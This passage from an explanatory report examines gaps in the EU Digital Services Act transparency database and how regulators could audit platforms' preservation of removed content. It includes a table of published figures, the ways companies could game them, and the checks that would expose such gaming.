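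In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) checked another 1.58 billion statements from 2024 and found little improvement. Four of the eight platforms, including TikTok and Facebook, never filled in any optional field. On average across the platforms, about 41 percent of statements gave only the vague reason that the content was outside the "scope of platform service". On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements that dated the moderation before the publication. X reported that people made 99 percent of its decisions, yet always on the day the content appeared, which the researchers considered implausible.

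Specific labels help explain why removals surge. When LinkedIn marked a surge of removals as election-related, the researchers could identify its cause, which they could rarely do for other platforms. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) also found that the database lacked important information about the types of content removed and whether decisions applied outside the EU.

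The database could still help an auditor choose what to test. Every statement has a unique identifier, so a regulator could pick 300 statements about violent content at random and ask the platform to produce each item or the record of its purge. The act also gives approved researchers a way to request data that isn't public, and Tessa and colleagues expect a new access portal to make such cross-checks easier. The platform would have to put the chosen items on hold immediately, because a 90-day timer could run out before the platform approved a request. The sample would miss any removal the platform never reported.

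The auditor also has to work fairly quickly. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), statements stay searchable for 180 days and downloadable in daily files for 540 days, after which the files move to storage that the public can't download from.

### What to publish, and how companies could game it

A platform or agent vendor should publish the results of these tests, but it could improve most of the figures without preserving anything more:

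| Figure to publish | How a company could game it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removed items it can restore | Leave out blocked uploads, or count compressed copies | An outsider's random sample of all removals, with original files counted separately |
| Median restore time | Leave out failures, or test only small files | The number of failures and the time taken by the slowest 5 percent |
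| Purges of items under hold | Place few holds, or lift them just before the purge | The number of holds requested, placed and lifted, and of purges soon after lifting |
| Share of known clips found by place and date | Choose clips with embedded locations, or return thousands of results | Clips chosen by an outside archive, and the number of results per search |
| Share of purges with a recorded authority | Issue one approval for everything | The number of items per approval, and how many someone checked |
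| Estimated evidence in classes with short retention | Define evidence narrowly | The written definition, and a second review by outside experts |
| Share of an agent's deletions and overwrites with a verified copy | Count only tools that save copies, and leave out terminal commands and cloud requests | A comparison of the whole system before and after each task |

The choice of what to count can hide a large loss. Before the fire, 99 percent of those 96 South Korean government systems had backups, but the one that didn't held 858 terabytes.

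A median can be just as misleading. Suppose a platform receives 100 requests, restores 60 items within two hours, takes a month to restore another 30 and never finds the last 10. Its median restore time is under two hours, and would still be under two hours if the platform had lost the other 40 items entirely.
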